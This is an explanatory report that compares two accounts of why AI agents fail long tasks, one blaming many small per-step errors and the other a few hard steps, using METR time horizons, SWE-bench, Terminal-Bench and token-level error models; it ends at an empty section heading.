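# Hard Steps and Small Slips in the Failure of Long AI Agent Tasks

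## Steps, runs and the question of where long tasks fail

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, a system trained to read and produce text, works on a task by using tools and responding to the results. People use agents to repair software, analyse data, search the web and operate other programs. Agents complete short tasks more reliably than long ones, and researchers disagree about where in long tasks the extra failures occur.

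Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* describes an agent as little more than a language model using tools in a loop, guided by feedback from its environment. The environment is whatever the tools act on, such as a folder of files or a web browser. The software that passes the model's commands to the tools and returns the results is called the harness, or scaffold. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of an agent is always a test of the model and harness together, so a step can be called difficult only for a particular pairing of the two.

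A step is one turn of the loop. It consists of a thought, an action and the environment's response, a form that *ReAct* (2022) set out and many later agents follow. In *ReAct*, a thought is text that the model writes for its own use. It changes nothing outside the model, so the environment returns no response until the model acts. A run is one attempt at a task, from the first step to the last, and a trace is the written record of a run.

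Suppose an online shop should ship orders of 50 euros or more for free, but a customer with an order of exactly 50 euros was charged for shipping. A programmer gives the bug report to an agent. In step 1 the agent opens the report, and the environment returns its text. In step 2 it searches the code for the word "shipping" and finds matches in three files. In step 3 it opens the most likely one and finds a function that waives the fee when the total is greater than 50. In step 4 it changes the condition to "50 or more". In step 5 it runs the shop's tests, which pass, and the run ends.

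Any of these steps could have gone wrong. For example, another file might hold a similar function that only displays the fee on the product page. If the agent edited that function instead, customers would still be charged the same fee as before.

### The product rule

Give each step a success probability: the chance that this agent does this step correctly, provided the earlier steps went well. If every step must succeed, and the agent never repairs an error, then the chance that the whole task succeeds is the product of the step success probabilities:

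P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If the five steps above have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.80, 0.98 and 0.99, their product is 0.73, which is lower than the probability of the worst step. Reliability engineers use the same product for machines whose parts must all work, but they have to assume that the parts fail independently. For agents, the calculation doesn't require that assumption as long as each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having gone well. It does require it if someone measures each step in isolation and then multiplies the results.

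Both of Anthropic's guides warn that agents' errors can compound, which can mean two things. One is that the chances of success at each step multiply, so an agent can often fail a long task even if it is as good at step 90 as it was at step 1. The other is that a mistake in one step can make the next steps worse, as when an agent misreads a file and then builds on the misreading. The product rule describes only the first. It counts a run as failed once any step fails, regardless of what the agent does afterwards.

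Two hypothetical tasks have 100 steps each. In the uniform task, every step has a 0.9931 probability of success. In the concentrated task, 98 steps are certain to succeed and the other two each have a 0.707 probability of success. The agent completes each task half the time, since 0.9931 to the power of 100 and 0.707 squared both round to 0.50.

Logarithms make the equality easy to see because they turn the product into a sum. A step with probability 0.9931 contributes about 0.0069 to the negative logarithm of success, so a hundred of them contribute about 0.69. A step with probability 0.707 contributes about 0.35, so two of them also contribute about 0.69. The success rate depends only on this total, not on how it is spread over the steps.

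Lengthening the tasks can reveal the difference between them. If the uniform task doubles to 200 steps of the same kind, its success rate falls to 0.25. The concentrated task's success rate stays at 0.50 if all the added steps are easy, however many there are, but it also falls to 0.25 if the hard steps double along with the easy ones.

| Task | 100 steps | 200 steps | 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
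| Uniform: every step at 0.9931 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Concentrated: two steps at 0.707, all added steps easy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Concentrated: hard steps grow in proportion to length | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

The top and bottom rows are identical, so even a perfectly measured curve of success against length can't distinguish many small slips from hard steps that turn up at a steady rate. A flat curve would be evidence against small slips, but a falling curve fits both explanations, and telling them apart requires examining what happened within the runs.

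### Hard steps and decisive steps

A hard step is one that a given agent is much less likely to complete successfully than the other steps in the task. The decisive step in a run is the one at which the chance of final success fell most. People often use the two terms interchangeably, but a step can easily be one without being the other.

Deleting a file takes one short command, and an agent will almost always get it right. But if an agent clearing away temporary files also deletes the only copy of the customer records it was supposed to convert, no later step can recover them, and the run fails even though the step was easy. Conversely, guessing which of forty files contains a fault may be hard, but a wrong guess does little harm if the agent opens the file, sees nothing wrong and tries another.

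How hard a step is depends on the task and the agent and takes many runs to measure, whereas a decisive step is the one that ruined a particular run. Under the product rule, every failed run of either the uniform or the concentrated task went wrong at exactly one step, so finding that step in a trace is no evidence that the task contained a hard step. The evidence would be other runs failing at the same step. In the concentrated task, 59% of the failed runs break at the earlier hard step and 41% at the later one, while in the uniform task no step accounts for more than 1.4% of the failures.

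### What SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench ask of an agent

Much of the evidence about long tasks comes from two benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with automatic grading.

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collects 2,294 repairs and additions to real software from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report faults in it ("issues"). The agent receives the text of an issue and the codebase as it stood before anyone fixed the issue, and it has to produce a change to the code. Tests that the agent never sees then decide the result. The changed code should pass the tests that the old code failed because of the issue, and it should still pass the tests that the old code passed.

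The codebases average about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines, while the fix that the human programmers adopted changes an average of 33 lines in one or two files. Much of the work is therefore finding the code to change. *SWE-agent* (2024), which describes a harness for this kind of problem, lists this subtask first and calls it localization, meaning the identification of the files and lines that cause the issue.

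Many studies use smaller subsets of SWE-bench. SWE-bench Lite has 300 problems, which Jimenez and colleagues chose to be more self-contained. SWE-bench Verified has 500, which OpenAI selected with the help of software engineers who removed problems with unclear descriptions or unfair tests. To compare language models on SWE-bench Verified, the SWE-bench team runs them all in the same simple *ReAct*-style loop with only a command line.

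In Terminal-Bench the agent works in a terminal, a text window for typing commands to a computer. Its tasks range more widely, over system administration, data analysis, security, machine learning and scientific computing. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists the four parts of each task: an instruction in ordinary language, a container (a sealed-off computer environment with the necessary software), a set of tests and a worked solution that proves the task is possible. One task is to build the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, from its source code.

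In another example from the launch of Terminal-Bench, the agent had to fit two known peaks in a light spectrum. The data file gave wavelengths instead of the wavenumbers customary in that field, but the agent looked for the peaks where they would have been if the data were in wavenumbers. The fitting procedure ran without an error but returned nonsense, including negative amplitudes, and the agent missed the problem when it checked the results. The mix-up over units looks decisive, but a single run can't show whether getting the units right was hard for this agent or whether the mistake was a slip it would have avoided in nine runs out of ten.

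The scores don't show where a run went wrong either, because each run is marked only as a pass or a fail. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* explains that Terminal-Bench's tests examine only the final state of the container and ignore the commands that led there. SWE-bench likewise tests only the finished code.

Some failures also come from flaws in the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 Verified problems that one of its models did not solve consistently over 64 runs each. Reviewers found serious flaws in 59% of them, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions or checked for things the issue never mentioned. The Terminal-Bench team (2026) repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, some because they allowed too little time or memory for a valid solution. Scores alone don't show whether a task is broken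 or contains a step the agent can't do. Anthropic advises that when a strong model fails a task on all of many runs, the task is probably at fault.

Memorization also biases SWE-bench results, but in the opposite direction. OpenAI found that the leading models it tested could reproduce some of the human fixes from memory, sometimes including file and function names. An agent that remembers where a fix belongs doesn't need to search for it, so its runs will make localization look easier than it would be in unfamiliar code.

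Terminal-Bench has changed so much between versions that a score means little without the version number. When the Terminal-Bench team released the harder version 3.0, it reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 model in the Claude Code harness solved 34% of the tasks, compared with 84% in version 2.1. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the Codex harness did equally well on version 3.0 while taking more actions and writing less text. The number of steps therefore depends partly on the agent, and "a task of 100 steps" is shorthand for a task that takes a certain agent about 100 steps. A run that is stopped by a time limit may also contain no wrong step. Version 4.0 gives every task eight hours, which the leading models seldom use up.

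### Three explanations and what depends on them

On the small-slips view, every step carries a small and roughly equal chance of error, and long tasks fail more often because they have more steps. On the hard-steps view, an agent almost always gets most steps right, and the outcome depends on a few hard ones. On the mix-of-tasks view, an agent nearly always completes some tasks and nearly always fails others, and success falls with length because the second kind is more common among the longer tasks in a test.

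The mix-of-tasks view concerns differences between tasks, while the other two concern what happens within a task. It also fits the central example. Suppose an agent always completes the same half of the 100-step tasks in a test and the same quarter of the 200-step tasks, and always fails the rest. Its average scores are 0.50 and 0.25, the same as for the uniform task, although chance plays no part in any run.

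Forecasts of what agents will be able to do depend on which view is right. If small slips are the cause, halving the error rate at every step doubles the length of task an agent completes half the time, and a forecaster can extrapolate from the error rate. If hard steps are the cause, the forecaster needs to know how many a month-long project contains and whether the next model will handle them. On the mix-of-tasks view, a trend measured on one set of tasks may not hold for a set with a different mix.

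The views also imply different priorities for people who build agents. Making one step of the uniform task perfectly reliable raises the success rate from 0.500 to 0.504, so only a general gain in reliability is worth pursuing. Doing the same for one hard step of the concentrated task raises the rate to 0.71. A developer who attributes failures to hard steps will therefore look for the missing skill, perhaps localization, and train the agent in it or build a tool for it.

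Suppose someone reviewing an agent's work has time to inspect ten of the hundred steps and corrects every error found there. In the uniform task, this raises the success rate from 0.50 to 0.54, whichever ten steps the reviewer picks. In the concentrated task, it raises the rate to 1 if the reviewer knows which two steps are hard. A reviewer who doesn't know and picks ten at random gets 0.54 on average, as in the uniform task. Hard steps make selective checking worthwhile only to the extent that someone can identify them before or during the run.

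## The case that failure is many small slips

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave the best-known version of this argument in lectures in 2023. Language models write one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. LeCun supposed that each token has some chance e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and that a model can't return once it has left. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

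P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

This is the product rule with every factor equal. If e is one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct 37% of the time, and an answer of 10,000 tokens is correct about once in 22,000 attempts. LeCun concluded that fixing the problem would require a major redesign of the models.

The algebra is correct, but the prediction depends on the size of e, which the formula doesn't specify. An agent that writes 50,000 tokens in a run and still succeeds half the time has an e of about 0.000014. Tokens are also an awkward unit for counting errors, because many differences in wording don't affect the result. In the shipping fee repair, the agent could have worded its thoughts in thousands of harmless ways, while the choice that mattered, between "more than 50" and "50 or more", took only a few tokens.

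Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, made the idea testable by proposing that an agent fails at a constant rate for each minute a human would need to do the task.

### METR's tasks and the 50% horizon

The data came from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defined an AI's 50% horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks at which the AI has a 50% success rate. The paper's 170 tasks covered software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, and a program could score each one. METR later enlarged the set to 228.

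METR measures the length of a task by hiring skilled professionals, giving them the same instructions as the agent and timing them. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so one very slow attempt has little effect on the result. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that a task typically gets about four human attempts. METR had no valid measurement for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

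Human time measures how long a task takes a person, not how long the agent runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are usually several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. A failure rate per human minute can therefore be treated as a failure rate per step only if the number of steps the agent takes grows in proportion to human time.

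METR gives an agent six runs at each task and fits a logistic curve to the passes and failures:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human t minutes, and the left side is the log odds of success. Each doubling of task length lowers the log odds by β. The odds are even when the right side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2 to the power of α/β minutes.

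When Ord wrote, the longest horizon was 59 minutes, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Opus 4.6 at about twelve (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours). By May 2026, METR warned that its tasks couldn't support estimates above 16 hours. It added longer tasks for its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finish tasks that take a human about a working week, roughly forty times the figure Ord had. The length now doubles about every 3.6 months, compared with the seven months Kwa and colleagues found.

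The lengths of the longest tasks are the least reliable part of the data. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January 2026 suite, and the human times in the November suite are also mostly estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, although the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. Ord's proposal depends on the shape of the curve, which an error confined to the long tasks would change. An error that stretched all the human times equally would change only the failure rate per minute.

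### A constant rate of failure

Ord's model comes from survival analysis, the study of how long things last before they fail. Its basic quantity is the hazard: the chance of failing in the next unit of length, given no failure so far. Let the hazard be λ per minute, and cut a task of t minutes into n equal pieces. The agent gets through one small piece with a probability of about 1 − λt/n, and through all of them with a probability of (1 − λt/n)ⁿ. As the pieces shrink, this approaches

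S(t) = e^(−λt)

where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718. The success rate S halves with every additional ln(2)/λ minutes of task, just as a radioactive sample halves over a fixed period. That half-life is the agent's 50% horizon, T₅₀, so the same curve can be written as S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀).

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. Ord uses this to explain why an agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two. If it has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work and the same chance of completing Tuesday's, it has a 25% chance of completing both.

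The horizon for any other success rate q follows from setting S(t) equal to q:

T_q = T₅₀ × ln(q) / ln(0.5)

The 80% horizon is therefore 0.32 times, and the 99% horizon about one sixty-ninth, of the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of 13 hours and a 99% horizon of 35 minutes. Ord calculated that, with horizons doubling every seven months, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the gap would be about 22 months.

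METR publishes 80% horizons, which can be used to test this prediction. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes, a quarter of the 50% horizon, which Ord considered close enough to a third given the noise. GPT-5 fits less well. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's figures as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, whereas with a constant hazard the 80% horizon would be 44 minutes.

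The gap widens on long tasks. At about nine hours, four times GPT-5's 50% horizon, a constant hazard implies a 6% success rate, while the logistic curve through METR's two figures gives 24%. However, METR derives both horizons from that fitted curve rather than a direct count, so its choice of curve may explain part of the disagreement. The 99% prediction matters most to anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised, but it is even harder to check. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, all very short.

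### Why small gains in accuracy buy long tasks

The same reasoning works with steps in place of minutes. If every step has success probability p, setting the product for H steps equal to a target success rate s and taking logarithms gives the longest task the agent can do at that rate:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For s = 0.5, H is 69 steps when p = 0.99 and 693 steps when p = 0.999. Raising accuracy by less than one percentage point lets the agent handle tasks ten times as long.

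| Step success probability | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

The length of task an agent can complete depends on its error rate per step, and going from 0.99 to 0.999 accuracy removes nine errors in ten. The same gain in accuracy therefore adds more steps when the agent is already more accurate. Raising the per-step accuracy p from 0.990 to 0.991 adds 8 steps to the 50% horizon, while raising it from 0.998 to 0.999 adds about 347, even though the second gain would look like noise on a test of single steps.

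Much of the appeal of the small-slips view is that it can account for a fortyfold rise in horizons without any new skill, as long as the error rate keeps falling. The web version of Ord's paper, published by Forethought (2025), adds more generally that dividing the hazard by k at every length multiplies every horizon by k, whatever the shape of the curve. Kwa and colleagues found doubling times of 212 days for the 50% horizon and 213 days for the 80% horizon. Ord takes the match as a sign that progress has consisted of halving the hazard at every length about every seven months.

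### What Ord infers about the cause

Ord drew exponential curves over METR's results for six agents and judged that they fitted about as well overall as METR's logistic curves, better for some agents and worse for others. Ord considers the exponential the more plausible starting point because it has one adjustable parameter instead of two.

Ord infers from the fit that long tasks consist of many subtasks in sequence, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that current agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. Ord calls the fit "indirect evidence" for this, which is about right. The model doesn't require the subtasks to be equal in length or difficulty. It treats a 60-minute task, six 10-minute tasks, and a 20-minute task followed by forty 1-minute tasks as equally risky, because only the total length affects the risk. Hard steps that arrive at a steady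 rate would therefore produce the same curve as many small slips.

Human success rates seem to follow a different pattern. In METR's data, humans succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. If they failed at a constant rate, they would succeed on about 6% of twelve-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggests that humans may be better at correcting failed subtasks, but also notes that the human figures pool people of different ability. Even if each person failed at a constant rate, the pooled curve would fall more slowly than an exponential, because stronger people would account for a growing share of the successes as tasks got longer.

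In a footnote, Ord extends this worry to the agents. Some tasks may be easier than others per minute of human time. If so, the average success rate over all tasks would also fall too slowly, even with a constant hazard within each task. METR's figures suggest that tasks do differ this way. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its 50% horizon, GPT-5 succeeded on every run for about a third of the tasks and failed on every run for another third. If it had the same hazard on all of them, six runs at a task would all succeed or all fail only about 3% to 7% of the time. A single half-life for each agent is too simple, whether or not the hazard is constant within a task.

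Ord presents the case as provisional. He claims only that something like a constant rate is "roughly true or stochastically true", and he asks for a formal comparison between the exponential and METR's curve. One way to compare them is to fit a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter that lets the hazard rise or fall with task length. Nguyen and Fithian instead let the data determine how difficulty changes with the time a task takes humans. Their curve is close to METR's assumption over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. This flat stretch is hard to reconcile with a constant hazard, under which an agent that succeeds on 90% of 2-minute tasks should succeed on only 21% of 30-minute ones.

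Ord also leaves open whether the pattern holds outside METR's tasks, which involve no other agents and only loose limits on resources. The horizons themselves may also be shorter outside those tasks. Faisal reports that the investor Ramez Naam used internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind to calculate 80% horizons on real work. Naam found horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, dozens of times shorter than extrapolation from METR's chart would suggest.

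### The assumptions the view needs

Critics of LeCun's formula usually start by attacking its assumption that errors are independent. Errors often share a cause. An agent that misunderstands the request in one run will make several mistakes in that run and none in the next. If an agent's chance of completing each step is 0.999 in half its runs and 0.98 in the other half, the average is 0.9895. Raising that average to the 400th power gives a success rate of 1.5% on a 400-step task, but the true rate is 34%, nearly all of it from the runs with the higher chance. When errors are concentrated in some runs, long tasks succeed more often than the average error rate implies.

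The view still holds if agents repair some of their errors. If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps but later fixes nine in ten of them with no lasting effect, only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage, and the 50% horizon is about 693 steps instead of 69. The curve is still exponential. METR's results reflect the rate of errors that the agent failed to repair, so seeing an agent correct itself doesn't refute Ord. The curve would no longer be exponential if the share of errors the agent repairs changed with the length of the task, for example because long tasks offer more chances to run tests.

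The failure rate must also stay the same throughout a task. An agent that hasn't yet failed must be as likely to fail in minute 500 as in minute 5, although by minute 500 it has a long history to keep track of and perhaps a working program to build on. METR's data can't test this, because they cover different tasks of different lengths and record only whether each run passed, not when a failed run went wrong. A medical survival study, by contrast, follows the same patients over time and records when each one dies. If agents made every fatal mistake in the first minute, and made such mistakes more often on longer tasks, METR's success curve could look the same.

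## The case that failure sits in a few hard steps

LeCun's formula gives every token the same chance of error. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) instead gives a few "key" tokens a high error rate and the rest a very low one, so the chance that an answer is correct depends mainly on how many key tokens it contains.

A token is key if getting it right depends on distant parts of the text or on general knowledge. Factual claims, logical connections, references to something mentioned earlier and changes of topic involve key tokens. Most other tokens finish a word, complete a common phrase or follow from what the text has already established. In the shipping fee repair, the symbol that turns "more than 50" into "50 or more" would be a key token, and the bracket that closes the line would not.

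If k of an answer's n tokens are key, the model is

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where e_key and e_non are the two error rates. This is still the product rule, with two different factors in place of one.

### Three ways for key tokens to grow

Suppose for now that the other tokens are never wrong. The probability of success is then (1 − e_key)ᵏ, which equals e^(−ck), where c = −ln(1 − e_key). How this probability falls with length n depends on how k grows with n, and Arbuzov and colleagues consider three possibilities.

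If k grows as the logarithm of n, then k = a ln(n) for some constant a, and the probability of success is n^(−ca), a power of the length. For example, if k = log₂(n) and e_key is 0.05, each doubling of the text adds one key token and multiplies the probability of success by 0.95. If k grows as the square root of n, the probability of success is e^(−c√n), a stretched exponential, and a text must be four times as long to contain twice as many key tokens. If k stops growing at some maximum, the probability of success stops falling. The argument for a maximum is that even a book may depend on a limited number of critical decisions.

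The table uses an e_key of 0.05 and an e_non of 0.0001. Its first row adds a fourth case, in which key tokens are a constant 9% of the text.

| Growth of key tokens | Key tokens in 1,000 | Success | Key tokens in 10,000 | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant share of 9% | 90 | 0.01 | 900 | almost 0 |
| Square root of length | 32 | 0.18 | 100 | 0.002 |
| Logarithm (base 2) of length | 10 | 0.54 | 13 | 0.19 |
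| Stops at 10 | 10 | 0.54 | 10 | 0.22 |

Because the share is constant, the success rate again decays exponentially with n. Putting k = 0.09n into the model gives a success rate of about 0.9953ⁿ, which is LeCun's formula with e = 0.0047.

In the bottom row, the number of key tokens doesn't change, yet success drops from 0.54 to 0.22, because 9,990 tokens that are each 99.99% reliable are all correct only 37% of the time. At 100,000 tokens, success would be about 1 in 37,000. Arbuzov and colleagues avoid this by assuming that e_non approaches zero as the text builds up, but success levels off only if e_non falls fast enough. An error rate of 0.1/i at position i, for example, would approach zero too slowly, because the expected number of errors would still grow, slowly but without limit.

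### Uneven steps do not help by themselves

The table may give the impression that long answers succeed more often when their errors are concentrated in a few places. In fact, for a given average accuracy, concentration makes success less likely. This follows from the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, which holds for any numbers that aren't negative: the nth root of their product is never greater than their ordinary average, and the two are equal only if all the numbers are equal. If the average step success probability is p̄, then

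p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ ≤ p̄ⁿ

If each of a task's 100 steps has a 0.99 chance of success, the task succeeds with probability 0.37. If 98 steps are certain to succeed and the other two each have a 0.5 chance, the average per step is still 0.99, but the task succeeds with probability 0.25. If 99 steps are certain and one is impossible, the average is again 0.99, but the task always fails. The concentrated task from the start of the report had the same overall success rate as the uniform one only because its average step accuracy was slightly higher, at 0.9941 instead of 0.9931.

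The improvement down the table therefore comes from a lower average error rate. The expected number of errors per thousand tokens is 4.6 with 90 key tokens and 0.6 with 10. Spreading those same errors evenly would give success rates of 0.010 and 0.549, slightly better than the 0.009 and 0.542 of the two-rate model. At any single length, LeCun's formula works almost as well if e is the true average error rate. The two-rate model adds a reason for that average to fall as texts get longer, but the reason holds only if key tokens become rarer.

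### Do key tokens become rarer in longer texts?

The 9% figure comes from *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (2024), in which Fang, Wang and colleagues measured how much distant text improves a model's predictions. For each token in a collection of government reports, they compared the probability a model gave the token after reading all the preceding text with the probability it gave after reading only a short stretch of that text. The full text raised the log probability by more than 2 for fewer than 10% of tokens, making those tokens more than seven times as likely.

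These tokens matter for work with long texts. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. When Fang and colleagues computed it only on selected key tokens, its correlation with models' scores on LongBench, a benchmark of tasks with long documents, was −0.96, compared with only −0.18 when computed over all tokens. But models don't necessarily mispredict tokens that depend on distant text. In fact, the selection rule excludes tokens that are hard to predict even with the full text available, and errors are most likely on those tokens.

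A bigger problem for the two-rate model is that 9% is a share, and a constant share puts the model in the top row of the table. For k to grow as the square root of n, the share would have to fall from 3.2% at 1,000 tokens to 1% at 10,000 and 0.3% at 100,000. A single percentage for a whole collection can't show whether the share falls this way.

Much of the other evidence has the same weakness. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a method that compresses 99% of a model's context with a loss of accuracy below 1.5%, and they argue that this requires k to have a ceiling. But if a method keeps 1% of every text, the amount it keeps grows in proportion to the text's length. They also cite experiments that changed a model's decision by altering a well-chosen 5% to 10% of the tokens, which is again a share of the text rather than a fixed number. They acknowledge that slower growth in k is a hypothesis, that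 nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark, and that they have not fitted the three curves to data.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, identified important tokens by their entropy, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. Entropy is zero when one token is certain and rises as probability spreads across more alternatives. They collected over a million tokens that the model Qwen3-8B wrote while solving problems from a mathematics competition. Half the tokens had entropy below 0.01. The tokens with the highest entropy were often words such as "however", "suppose" and "wait", where the reasoning could turn in a new direction.

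They then trained a larger model, Qwen3-32B, by rewarding correct answers, but let only the most uncertain 20% of tokens influence the training. It scored 8 points higher on the 2024 competition and 11 points higher on the 2025 one than it did after training on all tokens. This is good evidence that a minority of tokens steers a solution. It doesn't show whether the number of these tokens grows with the solution's length, because a cut-off at the top 20% selects a fifth of the tokens at any length. Uncertainty also isn't the same as error. When Wang and colleagues made the model choose somewhat more randomly at its uncertain tokens, its scores rose, so many of the alternatives must have been acceptable.

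One finding does suggest that key tokens become rarer as a text gets longer. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) finds that the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens, typically declines as a model writes. Early sentences set a direction, which leaves fewer choices for later ones. If the uncertain tokens are also the error-prone ones, they would make up a smaller share of a longer text.

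### From tokens to agent steps

The narrowing that happens as a model writes a single text may not happen over an agent's run, because the agent keeps receiving text it didn't write. *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization* (2025) reports a small experiment with two kinds of agent, one using a search engine and the other running Python code. In both, entropy rose sharply in the first 10 to 50 tokens after each tool call, and search results caused more uncertainty than Python output. If agents go wrong at these tokens, every step adds more of them, and k grows in proportion to the number of steps.

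Even a firm result about tokens would not settle whether failures are concentrated in a few steps. Suppose 9% of tokens are key, they are spread evenly, and an agent writes 200 tokens per step. Every step then contains 18 key tokens, and all steps may be equally likely to fail, as the small-slips view holds. In that case, errors concentrated in a small share of tokens would still be spread evenly across steps. The hard-steps view requires the difficult tokens to cluster in a few steps.

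A wrong token also needn't lead to a wrong step, since the agent may correct itself within the same thought before it acts. Arbuzov and colleagues leave the connection between tokens and reasoning steps to future work. Experiments that replay an agent's runs from the middle don't depend on that connection, because they measure how much individual steps affect the result.

Some evidence comes from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, in which Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes just over a million moves. They gave each move to a separate call of GPT-4.1 mini, with the current position and a rule for choosing the move, so every step was nearly the same kind of problem.

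The model's error rate on ordinary answers was around one in a thousand. If all steps had that rate, two independent attempts at the same step would both fail about once in a million steps, so the whole puzzle should contain only one or two steps where both fail. There were many more until the researchers began discarding overlong and badly formatted answers. The researchers settled each move by a vote among repeated attempts. Most moves needed only three votes, but the worst case, step 10,241, took 18. Some attempts at that step read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end and identified disk 14 as the top disk instead of disk 2.

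Meyerson and colleagues write that some steps were therefore much harder than others "for no apparent reason". This supports the idea that hard steps exist, but not that they are landmarks such as choosing a plan or finding a fault. It also gives no reason to expect hard steps to become rarer as tasks get longer. The average error rate per step stayed about the same as the researchers added disks, and if odd inputs cause the hard steps, a puzzle with twice as many moves should have about twice as many hard steps.

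### The studies of steep decline

Several well-known experiments found that accuracy drops sharply on longer problems, which seems to count against the theory that it declines slowly. In *The Architecture of Errors*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) re-examined five of these experiments and concluded that each measured the effect of something other than the number of tokens.

In one, Dziri and colleagues asked GPT-4 to multiply numbers. It got 59% of three-digit multiplications right but only 4% of four-digit ones. Arbuzov and colleagues attribute the drop to the number of intermediate results, nearly all of which are hard for the model. They add that the drop is too steep for a constant error rate, which a rough calculation supports. Multiplying two three-digit numbers requires nine products of single digits, and multiplying two four-digit numbers requires sixteen. If each product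 carried the same risk, a 59% success rate on the first task would imply 39% on the second. Arbuzov and colleagues take the steeper drop as a sign that larger problems involve new types of failure. A simpler possibility is that each operation becomes harder when the model has more digits to track. Either way, success falls faster than exponentially here, whereas they designed their 2025 model to explain why it should fall more slowly than that.

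Studies of long documents fit their reading better. Kuratov and colleagues hid facts in long texts and asked models questions about them. Accuracy fell sharply as questions required more facts, but most models answered single-fact questions well in texts of up to about 4,000 tokens. A system that first searched the text for relevant passages scored about 60% on single-fact questions regardless of length. Karpinska and colleagues asked GPT-4o to judge pairs of true and false claims about novels averaging 127,000 tokens. It judged both claims correctly for 60% of the pairs that depended on one sentence, 48% of those that depended on a passage and 42% of those that required understanding the whole book. The amount of information a model must combine clearly matters, but Karpinska and colleagues did not report accuracy by length, so their results can't show that length is unimportant.

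One argument for gentle decay fails because a constant error rate can explain the result it relies on. DeepSeek-R1 stays above 10% accuracy on problems with 130 operations, where Arbuzov and colleagues would expect a constant error rate to give almost zero. But an error rate of 1.8% per operation gives about 10%. They also argued in 2025 that equal, independent errors couldn't explain why a model does better when it solves a problem many times and gives its most common answer. In their 2026 paper, they accept that independent errors can produce similar gains.

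METR's results are also among the five. METR's curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, so at lengths far beyond the 50% horizon, success falls roughly as a power of the length, as it does when the number of key tokens grows logarithmically. This resemblance is weak evidence, because METR chose the logistic form and then fitted it to the data. Distinguishing human time from length also settles little here. Whether success falls with the number of tokens or the amount of work matters to someone who wants a model to read long documents, but an agent's longer tasks usually involve more work too, with more intermediate results, facts to combine and decisions.

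Arbuzov and colleagues largely accept this. They say that their framework "relocates rather than dissolves" the difficulty, and that reliability remains hard wherever the number of hard decisions grows with the task. They give long agent tasks as an example but have not tested the framework on agents. They also separate key tokens from hard ones, which the 2025 model treated as one group. In the newer framework, only some key tokens have a high error rate, and they do not estimate what fraction.

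The 2026 paper proposes that errors fall into a few recurring types, so developers can fix them one type at a time. One catalogue sorted the errors of 83 models on 35 datasets into 17 categories. In another study, two types of error accounted for 86% of failures on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The larger, at 64%, was Python's assertion error, which appears when a program runs but fails a test, so it covers almost any wrong answer. Even if errors fall into a few types, they could still be spread evenly across a run, because an agent could make the same kind of slip at any step.

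### Hard steps that arrive at a steady rate

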